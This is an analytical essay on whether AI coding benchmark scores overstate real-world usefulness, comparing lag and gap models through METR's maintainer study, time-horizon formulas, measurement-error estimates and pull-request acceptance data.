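*AI 2027* accepted that the record deserved attention, but replied that with earlier benchmarks it had been clearer that solving them would leave models far from superhuman coding. It also allowed for gaps it hadn't listed, and one of its forecasters put a 10% chance on superhuman coders arriving after 2050. Critics most often said the list left out the ability to come up with new ideas. The forecasters thought that a superhuman coder wouldn't need much of this ability and that models already had some. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* reports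 that the forecasting firm FutureSearch applied the same method and got a median of 2032, compared with 2027 and 2028 for two of the *AI 2027* forecasters.

The total time needed to close the gaps depends on whether each new one closes faster than the last. If the first takes two years, the next one year, and each later gap half as long as the one before, the whole series takes less than four years, however many gaps there are. If every gap takes as long as the first and new ones keep appearing, the series never ends. The chess example doesn't show which pattern to expect, because chess was so far from ordinary work. By 2026 the AI Futures Project had partly avoided the problem by basing its forecasts on uplift and revenue as well as time horizons, as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains. This helps because even a gap that nobody has identified should still hold down uplift and revenue.

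A related argument comes from everyday use. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could beat many professional programmers in a coding contest, yet some of them found that it couldn't do their job unsupervised for even an hour. They struggled to say what was missing, and used words like "taste" and "agency". Suppose a developer asks for a faster export function and the program has two. A colleague would ask which one, while a model might pick one and rewrite it. The mistake is obvious to the developer but hard to put in a benchmark, because whether a question is useful or annoying depends on what the developer and the model have already discussed. If people could describe such shortcomings precisely, somebody would build a test and AI companies would train models on it.

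Complaints about a particular model go out of date quickly, and time horizons have grown from about an hour to about a day since then. Hong's finding that no model met Epoch's standard for an employee suggests that the general complaint has lasted better. But almost no amount of progress could disprove it, because its supporters can reclassify each solved problem as "measurable". Counting how often people have to step in during ordinary work would be a fairer test, and would not require defining taste.

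### Unstated requirements

Microsoft gives the example of an in-house framework that looks like Django, a popular Python web framework, but works differently in critical ways. A model that is excellent at Django may write code that would be right in Django but is wrong in the in-house framework. Tests won't necessarily catch the mistake. For example, a company might have its own login library that records every access for its auditors. If a model writes a new login check instead of using the library, the code might pass every login test but leave no record, and nobody would notice until the audit.

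If a model breaks unstated requirements at a constant rate, that alone caps its field horizon. A model with a 2% chance of breaking one in each hour of human-equivalent work would get through 98% of one-hour tasks without a violation, but only 45% of 40-hour tasks. Its 50% field horizon couldn't exceed about 34 hours, even if it never made an ordinary programming error.

The rate is unlikely to stay constant, though, because teams can write down some of their conventions and better models can infer others. Microsoft also points out that a model with a lower SWE-bench score might do better in a given company because it follows the team's instruction files more precisely. Companies can test for this, and Microsoft suggests starting with five to ten of the team's own common tasks. Unstated requirements therefore support the weak form most clearly, and support the stronger forms only if nobody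 has recorded the knowledge and models don't get better at asking for it.

### Human checking

An agent can write a 3,000-line change to a payment system in an hour. If the change charges customers twice, the engineer who approved it has to answer for that. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stern distinguishes three ways of working with this problem. In "white box" work, a person reads every line, which nobody can do at thousands of lines an hour. In "black box" work, people ship the code with minimal checks, which is too fragile for a product with many users. Stern prefers a "grey box", in which the engineer writes a precise specification, checks evidence that the code meets it, and remains fully responsible for the code.

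Some projects already limit outside contributions. In February 2026, the programmer Armin Ronacher described how Pi, an open-source project, automatically closes proposed changes from untrusted contributors.

The need for human checking is the best support for the strong form. If two hours of a ten-hour job go to checking that only a person can do, the uplift can't exceed 5x. Better models may not reduce those two hours by much. METR notes that an AI that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work.

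Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model around this limit. More computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task in the model, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and falls much less. The difference between what agents can do and what people can check therefore grows, and the capacity to check caps the value people get from the agents. They add that companies that automate junior work also stop producing the experienced people who could do the checking later. The argument is theoretical, and the cap follows largely from the assumption that human verification can't speed up much.

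That assumption is open to doubt, since software can do some of the checking. AAIF's *Code is cheap, proof is the bottleneck* describes an AI reviewer at Datadog, where nearly 10,000 proposed changes go through each week. The reviewer looks only for reliability risks, verifies each concern and points to the exact line. Programmers also long ago stopped reading the machine code that compilers produce, because compilers proved reliable enough to trust.

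Catalini and colleagues object that AI reviewers share blind spots with the AI that wrote the code. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults independently, together they miss 1%, but if they miss the same faults, they still miss 10%. The ceiling therefore depends on how much the reviewer's mistakes differ from those of the AI that wrote the code, and on how many faults a company will tolerate. Experimental code that a researcher runs once needs far less checking than a payment system.

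### Narayanan and Kapoor on reliability and deployment

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known general case that AI's effects will be slow. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they separate progress in AI methods from building useful products and from adoption, and argue that the later stages determine how quickly AI has an effect. AlphaZero learned to play board games in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took over two decades because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects on the wider economy to take decades as well.

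Slow adoption alone suggests a long delay, which fits the constant-lag model at least as well as the persistent-gap model. Poor reliability is a better argument for a persistent gap. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan tested agents built on 14 models released over 18 months. They ran each task five times with reworded instructions, introduced faults into the agents' tools, and asked the agents how confident they were. Accuracy improved substantially, but reliability improved only modestly. Agents often failed on tasks they had solved before, and on one benchmark most models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Neither benchmark was about coding, but the same problem applies there. If 1% of an agent's changes are bad and the agent can't identify them, someone has to check every change.

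For high-stakes work without supervision, Rabanser and colleagues think agents need to be right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time, and they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the last. But this is compatible with a constant lag. On METR's curve, with the β of 0.56 implied by GPT-5's figures, going from 90% to 99% success on tasks of a given length takes about four doublings of the time horizon, and so does going from 99% to 99.9%. At doubling times of 89 to 131 days, each step would take roughly 12 to 18 months. This is a long extrapolation, and METR's author estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. If rare failures have different causes from common ones, the curve may not hold at such high success rates.

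Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, argue for something close to a ceiling on AI's productivity gains. They compare software work to a sandwich whose layers are deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes testing and taking responsibility. They argue that AI has compressed the middle layer, but that this layer was never the main constraint, since earlier studies put coding at 9% to 61% of developers' time. They also cite a study of 100,000 GitHub developers in which agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases.

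In their view, better models won't shrink the other two layers. Once AI can make a decision well, every competitor can use it to make that decision equally well, so human effort moves to harder decisions. Societies can also choose to keep people accountable through norms and liability law, even if the technical reasons for doing so disappear.

This argument is more persuasive about jobs than about productivity. If engineers move on to harder decisions because AI handles the easier ones, each engineer is getting more done, and uplift keeps rising. Accountability doesn't require a fixed number of hours from a person either, since executives already answer for code they have never read. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, accepts that benchmarks can mislead and that reliability lags, but objects that they use these points to play down how large the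 effects of AI will be.

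## What each model predicts and how to tell them apart

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original set. According to Newsroom America, people disagree about how to interpret this gap. Supporters of both the constant-lag and persistent-gap models can cite it, and one measurement can't settle the argument because the two models differ in how they predict the gap will change. Writing each model as a formula makes those differences precise.

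### Formulas for a lag and a gap

Let b(t) and f(t) be the base-2 logarithms of the benchmark horizon and the field horizon at time t, with both horizons measured in hours. When b or f increases by 1, the corresponding horizon doubles.

| Model | Formula |
|---|---|
| Constant lag | f(t) = b(t − L) |
| Fixed ratio | f(t) = b(t) − g |
| Slower slope | f(t) = r · b(t) − g, with r between 0 and 1 |
| Ceiling | f(t) = b(t) − g, up to a maximum of c |

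Here L is the lag and g is the gap in doublings. For the slower slope, g is the gap when the benchmark horizon is one hour. The fixed ratio, slower slope and ceiling are the weak, middle and strong forms of the persistent-gap model.

If the benchmark horizon B doubles every d months, a lag of L months leaves the field horizon F behind by L/d doublings, so

B / F = 2^(L/d)

Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time d at about 3.6 months. At that pace, a ratio of 32 is five doublings, or an 18-month lag. A ratio of 1,000 would be a lag of about three years, so even a very large ratio can correspond to a fairly short delay.

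A fixed ratio has some precedent among benchmarks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found broadly similar growth trends in areas from scientific questions to self-driving, although many individual estimates were noisy. Levels differed far more than trends did. METR estimated that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because the models perceive screens poorly. At a seven-month doubling time, that is a lag of about three to four years.

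With a slower slope, the lag grows by 1 − r months every month, whatever the doubling time. If r is 0.8, an 18-month lag becomes 20.4 months a year later. The measurement errors described below would make that 2.4-month increase hard to detect. Once the field horizon reaches a ceiling, the lag grows by a full month every month.

A gradual ceiling can also look like a lower slope. One simple formula is 1/F = 1/(kB) + 1/C, where F is the field horizon, C is the ceiling, and kB is what the field horizon would be without a ceiling. The slope at any moment is then 1 − F/C, which is 0.5 when the field horizon is half the ceiling. A measured r of 0.5 could therefore mean slow growth without limit or a ceiling one doubling away. Researchers would have to see whether r keeps falling to tell which.

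### When growth changes speed

On a logarithmic chart, a constant lag moves the benchmark line to the right and a fixed ratio moves it down. The results differ only if the growth rate changes, which bends the line. The field horizon then bends L months after the benchmark horizon and at the same height if the lag is constant, or on the same date and at a lower height if the ratio is fixed.

The benchmark trend does seem to have steepened. METR's first estimate of the doubling time was about seven months, roughly twice the current figure. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fitted a trend to frontier models from before the era of coding agents, then compared it with the eight frontier models that came later. All eight had longer horizons than the trend predicted, by a median factor of 3.6, though the choice of models and changes in the tasks may account for some of the difference.

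The table below shows what each model predicts if the doubling time drops from 7 months to 3.6. All four models start with an 18-month lag, which is equivalent to a ratio of about 6 at the old pace. The slower-slope model uses r = 0.8, and the ceiling model assumes that the field horizon reaches its ceiling on the day growth speeds up.

| Months since the speed-up | Constant lag | Fixed ratio | Slower slope | Ceiling |
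|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6x, 18 months | 6x, 18 months | 6x, 18 months | 6x, 18 months |
| 6 | 10x, 18 months | 6x, 12 months | 7x, 15 months | 19x, 24 months |
| 12 | 18x, 18 months | 6x, 9 months | 9x, 12 months | 60x, 30 months |
| 18 | 32x, 18 months | 6x, 9 months | 12x, 13 months | 190x, 36 months |
| 36 | 32x, 18 months | 6x, 9 months | 24x, 16 months | 6,100x, 54 months |

The first year is misleading. Under a constant lag, the field horizon keeps doubling every seven months until the speed-up reaches it, so for 18 months it looks just like a slower slope with r of about 0.5. Under a true slower slope, the lag shrinks for about a year before it grows again, so an observer could easily conclude that the gap was closing.

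If the bend came in early 2024, an 18-month lag would have brought the ratio to about 32 in the second half of 2025 and kept it there. Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 are near that level, but Naam also found that the gap was growing, which a constant lag can explain only if benchmark progress had sped up again. It may have, since the doubled pace at Anthropic that Mowshowitz reported began around October 2025. In that case, an 18-month lag would predict a rising ratio until about April 2027.

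This lets defenders of a constant lag explain each new widening by another speed-up. If growth accelerates continuously, the ratio never levels off. Moss's *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) argues that the existing data fit several growth curves, so continuous acceleration is hard to rule out. A fair test would require defenders to state L and the date of the bend before they see the field data.

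### Why percentage scores mislead

Most published comparisons use percentages instead of horizons, and a gap in percentage points can widen or narrow while the lag stays the same. Suppose benchmark and field scores follow the same S-shaped logistic curve, with a slope of 2 per year, and the field score is exactly one year behind:

| Year | Benchmark score | Field score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
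| −1 | 12% | 2% | 10 |
| 0 | 50% | 12% | 38 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 27% | 46 |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 38 |
| 2 | 98% | 88% | 10 |

The gap between the scores nearly quadruples from year −1 to year 0 and almost vanishes from year 1 to year 2, but neither change is evidence about the lag.

Measuring the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, avoids this problem in the example, where the gap is always 2. With real scores, the gap can shrink in percentage points while growing in log-odds. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI coding research, lists results for two Claude models on SWE-bench Verified and its harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% and 69.2%, a gap of 19.4 points, while the stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% and 80.0%, a gap of 15.0 points. But the gap in log-odds is larger for Fable 5, whose odds of success on Verified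 are 4.75 times its odds on Pro, compared with about 3.5 times for Opus 4.8.

Neither comparison is strong evidence. Fable 5 scored 95% on Verified, well above the maximum of about 84% implied by OpenAI's review, so memorized answers may have raised its score.

 

Benchmark saturation makes field scores falsely appear to be catching up. *Vibe Coding* reports that frontier models score at least 95% on HumanEval and MBPP, two early sets of short Python problems, and that most of the remaining errors come from faults in the data. Because these benchmark scores can barely rise further, any field score that is still rising will narrow the gap.

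### Scales that only rank models

A more basic objection is that benchmarks may only rank models. If one model scores 60% and another 40%, the first is probably better, but the scores don't measure by how much. A different choice of questions could widen some gaps between scores and narrow others without changing the order. Ratios, slopes and any claim that progress has sped up all depend on the size of those gaps.

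This objection doesn't affect the lag itself, which is the time since the benchmark horizon was at the field horizon's current level. If the field horizon is now an hour, the lag is measured from early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a benchmark horizon of an hour. Relabeling "one hour" as "level 7" on both scales wouldn't change that date.

Only a bend in the horizon trend can distinguish a constant lag from a fixed ratio, but the scale itself could cause one. The benchmark horizon rose quickly through the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found tasks almost equally hard. A field horizon on the same scale would later rise quickly through the same range, which is the pattern a constant lag predicts. Bends at longer horizons are therefore better evidence.

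Nguyen and Fithian also found some support for the scale as a whole. They estimated a single ability for each AI from its successes and failures, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), so each doubling of METR's horizon corresponds to a roughly equal gain in the odds of success on METR's tasks. It does not necessarily correspond to an equal gain in usefulness, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the pattern will continue for tasks longer than METR's current ones.

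### How measurement errors change the estimated lag

If a horizon is wrong by a factor of x, the estimated lag is wrong by d · log₂(x) months. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the known sources of error have these effects:

| Source of error | Factor | Change in estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| METR's correction to its curve fitting | up to 1.25 | about 1 month |
| Leaving out failed human attempts | 1.28–1.47 | 1–2 months |
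| Human times off by as much as one person differs from another | 2.3 | 4 months |
| Timing newcomers instead of people who know the code | 5–18 | 8–15 months |
| Ignoring differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length, at 80% success | about 10 | 12 months |
| Bottom to top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 13 months |

ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis estimated the effects of failed attempts and of differences between people, and also widened the confidence intervals for horizons by 14%. These effects are modest next to an 18-month lag. The reanalysis could not test another bias that might matter more. If stronger programmers attempted the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons would be growing faster than METR's chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

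An error that affects both horizons equally cancels out of the ratio, so the largest risk is timing different kinds of people for each horizon. METR times newcomers to the code, while people estimating the length of tasks at their own company usually know the code. A mismatch as large as the one on METR's own codebase would create an apparent lag of 8 to 15 months even if the AI did equally well on both sets of tasks. Because the mismatch would stay the same from year to year, it would look like a fixed ratio.

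The tenfold error in the table is an estimate by Moss, who thinks METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long because tasks that take people equally long can differ a lot in difficulty for an AI. The hard tasks lower the 80% horizon more than the easy ones raise it. A lag calculated from 80% horizons could therefore be very different from one calculated from 50% horizons.

Saturation makes these problems worse for the newest models. In a note on modelling choices, METR (2026) reported that correcting a curve-fitting mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Earlier models' horizons changed less, so the correction lowers the slope of the trend as well as its level. Cotra's interval for Opus 4.6 is wide enough that an 11-month lag could instead be two years.

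The choice of tasks can change the trend even when the models stay the same. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set, its horizon estimate for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. Between those two models, the horizon doubled about four times on the old tasks (every 5.2 months or so) and almost six times on the new ones (every 3.6 months), although noise and new testing software account for some of the difference. Comparing today's field horizon with a benchmark horizon from two years ago therefore requires benchmark figures from the same tasks.

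A field horizon may also be poorly defined, because it makes sense only if AI systems fail more often on longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that the time a task takes humans only weakly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR also notes that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate.

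When success depends only weakly on task length, small improvements produce large changes in the horizon. If a model's success rate on tasks of a given length rises from 50% to 55%, its horizon grows by 28% with the β of 0.56 implied by GPT-5's figures, but quadruples with a β of 0.1. When the dependence is weak, success rates on a fixed set of tasks would be more informative than a horizon.

### Separating adoption from capability

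The delay probably combines time to adapt with a gap in capability. If adapting takes A months and the capability gap is g doublings, then

f(t) = b(t − A) − g

and, under steady growth, the total lag is A + g · d. Faster progress shrinks only the second term. For example, suppose an 18-month lag at a seven-month doubling time is half adoption and half capability. When the doubling time drops to 3.6 months, the lag falls to 13.6 months and the ratio rises from 6 to about 14. Both change, so neither pure model fits.

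In principle, measuring the lag before and after the speed-up is enough to calculate both parts. Dividing the change in the lag by the change in the doubling time gives g, which is about 1.3 doublings here. But an error of four months in one of the lags would change g by 1.2 doublings, nearly as much as g itself.

A more promising test is to keep the model fixed while people spend 18 months improving their instructions, tools and checks. Its field horizon should rise to its benchmark horizon if the shortfall is due to an adoption lag, but should remain somewhat lower if there is a capability gap. This test doesn't require a change in the speed of progress, and researchers could approximate it by giving old models the best current tools. They would have to make sure the tools didn't do work that the old model could never have done, because they would then be measuring a different system.

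Uplift, the change in developer speed from using AI, cannot be converted directly into a time horizon. METR points out that the conversion requires knowing how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves, which takes detailed records such as screen recordings. Doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI can take over, so flat uplift would not by itself show that the field horizon had stopped growing.

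### Predictions and the ideal test

| Observation | Constant lag | Fixed ratio | Slower slope | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of horizons under steady growth | Stays the same | Stays the same | Grows | Doubles with each benchmark doubling |
| Lag under steady growth | Stays the same | Stays the same | Grows by 1 − r months per month | Grows by one month per month |
| Benchmark growth speeds up | Field growth speeds up L months later | Field growth speeds up at once | Field growth speeds up at once but remains slower | Field horizon doesn't respond |
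| Benchmark growth stops | Gap closes within L months | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| People keep adapting to one old model | Field horizon catches up, if the lag comes from adoption | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap remains |

The ideal experiment would use one fixed set of real tasks and score every answer in two ways. Several companies could set aside 300 jobs from their own backlogs, ranging from ten minutes to several weeks, and keep them private so that no model could train on them. Employees who know the code would time all the jobs. For each answer, an automated grader would run the tests, and reviewers who didn't know which model wrote it would decide whether they would use it. The test results would give a benchmark horizon, and the reviewers' decisions would give a field horizon. Because both would be based on the same jobs and human times, most of the errors above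 would cancel out.

Researchers could then run many generations of models and plot one horizon against the other. A slope of 1 would point to a fixed ratio, a lower slope would give r, and a line that flattened would suggest a ceiling. Repeating the runs a year or two later with better tools would show how much of the gap came from adoption.

*RealSWE* (2026) ran part of this test. It gave seven models the same tasks in two forms, as the original benchmark descriptions and as the sparser requests that real users write. All seven solved fewer tasks from the realistic requests, and they lost similar shares of their original scores. The agents explored the code more to make up for the missing information, but not enough to recover the loss. MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second, so the order of models on a benchmark may not hold for real requests.

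A similar proportional loss for every model could indicate a ceiling. If models always lost a quarter of their score, a model with a perfect benchmark score would still solve only 75% of realistic requests. But better models might learn to infer what users leave out, and testing seven models at one time can't show whether the loss shrinks from one generation to the next.

Running the full test on past generations of models is already difficult. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the enlarged task set, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available. Models with downloadable weights stay available, so they are the best candidates for a test that needs to run for years.

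## Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

METR's maintainer study, published in March 2026, is close to the ideal experiment because maintainers, who decide what code goes into a project, reviewed the same AI-written patches that SWE-bench Verified's automated grader scored. The patches came from five models released between June 2024 and September 2025, so the results can show both the gap between passing the grader and being accepted by maintainers and how that gap changed over time. The gap is large and fairly certain, but whether it was widening depends on which models and projects are included.

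### How METR ran the study

METR recruited four maintainers by cold email, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and pytest, a testing tool. Their projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues, and the models' test scores on those 95 were close to their scores on the full set. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches for the same issues, which the projects had merged years ago. METR did not tell them who had written each patch.

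Maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood when each issue was open. The projects' automatic checks no longer ran on such old versions, so the maintainers had to rely on an assurance that the patches had passed tests. They were also told to overlook missing tests, which made the review easier for the AI patches to pass than a normal one.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the grader. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches covering 27 issues, and they found a valid fix on only one issue. The grader's error rate was therefore much lower than OpenAI's review of the benchmark's tests would suggest. But OpenAI looked only at problems that a strong model kept failing, and the 31 patches weren't a random sample either.

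The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, even though their own projects had merged all of them. METR treated this as noise in the review process and divided every AI acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Because there were only 47 human patches, the true human rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 80%, and the published error margins don't include this uncertainty. Across that range, though, the average gap between the test pass rate and the adjusted maintainer acceptance rate would still be 16 to 29 points.

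A bigger limitation is that the study compares finished human work with AI first drafts, since the agents had no chance to revise their patches after review.

### A large gap and a doubtful trend

Adjusted acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the grader's score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. It also rose more slowly, by 9.6 points a year, but here the standard error was 5.5, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20. The estimates change a lot with the choice of data:

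| Data included | Average gap (points) | Acceptance rose more slowly by (points a year) | Standard error of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All five, without the 68% adjustment | 34.9 | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Only models that were state of the art at release | 20.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx | 23.3 | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest | 43.1 | 23.7 | 10.5 |

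The gap appears in every row. Excluding GPT-5 cuts the trend by more than half, because GPT-5 came late in the period and the maintainers judged its code quality to be much worse than that of the Claude models. On scikit-learn the trend reverses, with acceptance rising faster than test scores. The standard errors also treat the five models as fixed, so they don't reflect how the trend could have differed with another five.

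Without the adjustment, the slowdown is statistically significant, at more than three standard errors. But some of the 15.5 points comes from strict reviewers and would remain even if the models were improving equally fast on both measures. If maintainers reject a third of patches that are good enough to merge, raw acceptance can rise only about two thirds as fast as patch quality.

The adjusted and unadjusted figures together imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted acceptance by about 18. Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* disputes that acceptance rose at all. It predicted each model's acceptance rate from the other four models' rates and found that a flat line had a lower average squared error than a rising one (0.0100 against 0.0129). It concluded from this that language models had not become better at programming for over a year.

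This conclusion is much too strong for five data points. When the first or last model is left out, a sloping line has to be extrapolated from four noisy points, so it can predict the missing point less accurately than a flat line even if the trend is real. A LessWrong commenter on *Are LLMs not getting better?* also pointed out that the sample mixes Sonnet models with the flagship Opus and GPT-5, which could obscure a trend, and that it stops before Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

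### Why maintainers rejected patches

The reasons maintainers rejected patches are some evidence against stagnation. Many more patches passed the tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more that passed without properly fixing the issue. Acceptance barely rose from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, but on many issues Opus 4's patch passed the tests and fell short only on code quality, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality.

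The acceptance rate can stay flat even as patches improve, because a working but clumsy patch and a broken one both count as rejections. The working patch usually leaves the developer less to do.

The shift doesn't fit either family of models well. A persistent-gap model would predict that rejections concentrate on code quality, which is hard for a program to grade. They did for a while, but then Sonnet 4.5 improved on code quality. A constant-lag model would fit better if newer patches were failing only at the last step. In that case, most of the slowdown should have disappeared when METR tried a looser standard, counting a patch as successful if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. But success on that standard still rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores.

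### How long a delay the gap implies

A gap in percentage points can widen while the delay stays the same, so it is more useful to find when test scores were at the current level of acceptance. On the fitted trend, Sonnet 4.5's adjusted acceptance in September 2025 was about 42%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, passed the tests on 32% of the issues, and 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, passed on 54%. The delay was therefore between 7 and 15 months, and interpolating between the two models gives about a year.

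METR also converted both measures into 50% time horizons, which allows the same calculation for the other models. The delays below come from interpolating between the grader's horizons on a logarithmic scale:

| Model | Horizon by grader | Horizon by maintainers | Ratio | Implied delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2x | No earlier model to compare |
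| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5x | 6–7 months |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9x | 11 months |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20x | More than 13 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 6x | 12–13 months |

The apparent rough doubling of the delay in seven months is not reliable evidence against a constant-lag model. The maintainer horizons of GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, released less than two months apart, differ by a factor of four. Horizons of 2 to 8 minutes are also extrapolations, since the benchmark puts every task under 15 minutes into a single category. The 95% interval for the difference in doubling times runs from −158 months to 2 months, and METR draws no conclusion from it about the trend.

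The one-year figure for Sonnet 4.5 is more believable because two calculations give it, though both use the same reviews. It is shorter than the 15 to 23 months implied by Naam's ratios, which makes sense because the study changed only who judged the patches. The tasks were still small, self-contained benchmark issues.

### Larger tasks

Patches for larger tasks did worse in an earlier and much smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025). METR gave 18 issues from two open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The issues had taken the projects' developers between 20 minutes and four hours, and the human solutions changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of the patches and judged that none could be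 merged without changes.

One task was to add a function that runs a given operation on every element of an array. The agent's function worked, but the reviewer found problems with its tests, documentation and formatting, and estimated that fixing them would take 30 minutes.

The two studies don't establish that the gap grows with task size, though it may. None of the 15 patches in the earlier study was good enough to merge, but 11 of them had also failed the tests. If half of all passing patches were good enough to merge, there would still be a 6% chance that none of the other four would be. The earlier study also used a stricter standard. All four patches lacked adequate tests, a flaw that reviewers in the 2026 study were told to ignore.

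An acceptance rate reveals little about time saved. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a patch that had passed the tests, and 42 minutes per patch across all 15. Writing the code from scratch had taken 1.3 hours. A set of patches with an acceptance rate of zero could therefore have saved almost half the work, before counting the time spent instructing the agent and reading its code. The repair times are very rough guesses by people who don't maintain the projects.

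METR also found that the agent made decent but incomplete progress on documentation, tests and style. It thought these might be lagging behind core functionality but improving as fast. METR said much depends on whether AI judges can grade these qualities well enough for their grades to be used in training. If they can, that weakens one of the main reasons to expect a persistent gap, which is that code quality can't be graded automatically.

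### Pull requests on GitHub

Outside experiments, agents submit their work as pull requests, proposed changes that a project can merge or close, which provide far larger samples. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, collected 456,535 pull requests by five coding agents up to June 2025. In popular projects, acceptance ranged from 38% for GitHub Copilot to 65% for OpenAI's Codex, compared with 77% for humans. The researchers contrasted these rates with scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

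Part of that shortfall seems to be due to timing. Copilot's accepted and rejected shares add up to only 70%, presumably because the remaining requests were still open. Among requests with a decision, acceptance was 50% to 75% for the five agents and 83% for humans, a smaller but still clear gap.

Acceptance rates have not risen much over time. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,156 closed pull requests that someone other than their creator had reviewed or commented on. Acceptance rose steadily only for Cognition's Devin, by 0.77 percentage points a week, from about 60% to 80% over 32 weeks. The other four agents stayed roughly flat, but the data for three of them cover only 11 to 13 weeks, which is too short to detect anything but very fast improvement.

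Meanwhile, new features grew as a share of the agents' work, by about 10 percentage points for Devin and 18 for Claude Code. Projects accepted only 66% of new features, compared with 82% of documentation changes, so this shift could hide some improvement behind a flat acceptance rate. The effect would be small, since moving 18% of an agent's work from documentation to features would lower its acceptance rate by only about 3 points. Features may also have become harder over time, which these broad categories can't show.

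*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) tracks 9,428 agent pull requests up to November 2025 and divides each project's period of agent use into four equal parts. The estimated chance of a merge was 65.4% in the first part and 67.7% in the last, with no statistically significant differences, while the human rate stayed near 85%. If agents fell short mainly because teams were not yet used to them, the agent rate should have risen more as projects gained experience, so this is mild evidence against that explanation, at least over periods of months.

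A flat acceptance rate is only mild evidence about progress, because people choose which tasks to give an agent. Suppose a team delegates tasks on which it expects the agent to succeed two times in three. When a better model arrives, the team gives it harder tasks, and the acceptance rate stays at two thirds. The flat rate is therefore consistent with both fast progress and no progress. A fixed set of tasks, like METR's, avoids this problem.

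Many merges also involve little or no human judgment. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of being opened. Only 39.7% of all agent pull requests received a review or comment from another account. The receiving project accounted for about two fifths of the variation in how long agent pull requests took to resolve, even after controlling for the agent and the change itself.

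Amplifying's *Coding Agents* gives 2026 merge rates of 91.5% for Claude Code and 87.1% for Codex, far above the 52.5% and 65.3% that Li and colleagues found in 2025. The higher rates don't prove that acceptance has caught up with benchmarks. Amplifying warns that a high merge rate combined with a low review rate means that the agent is merging its own work.

### Newer models

The best evidence on 2026 models comes from a benchmark built by Cognition. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by more than 20 open-source maintainers, who also listed their requirements for merging a solution. Tests check some of these requirements and a language model checks others, such as style. A solution that misses any essential requirement scores zero.

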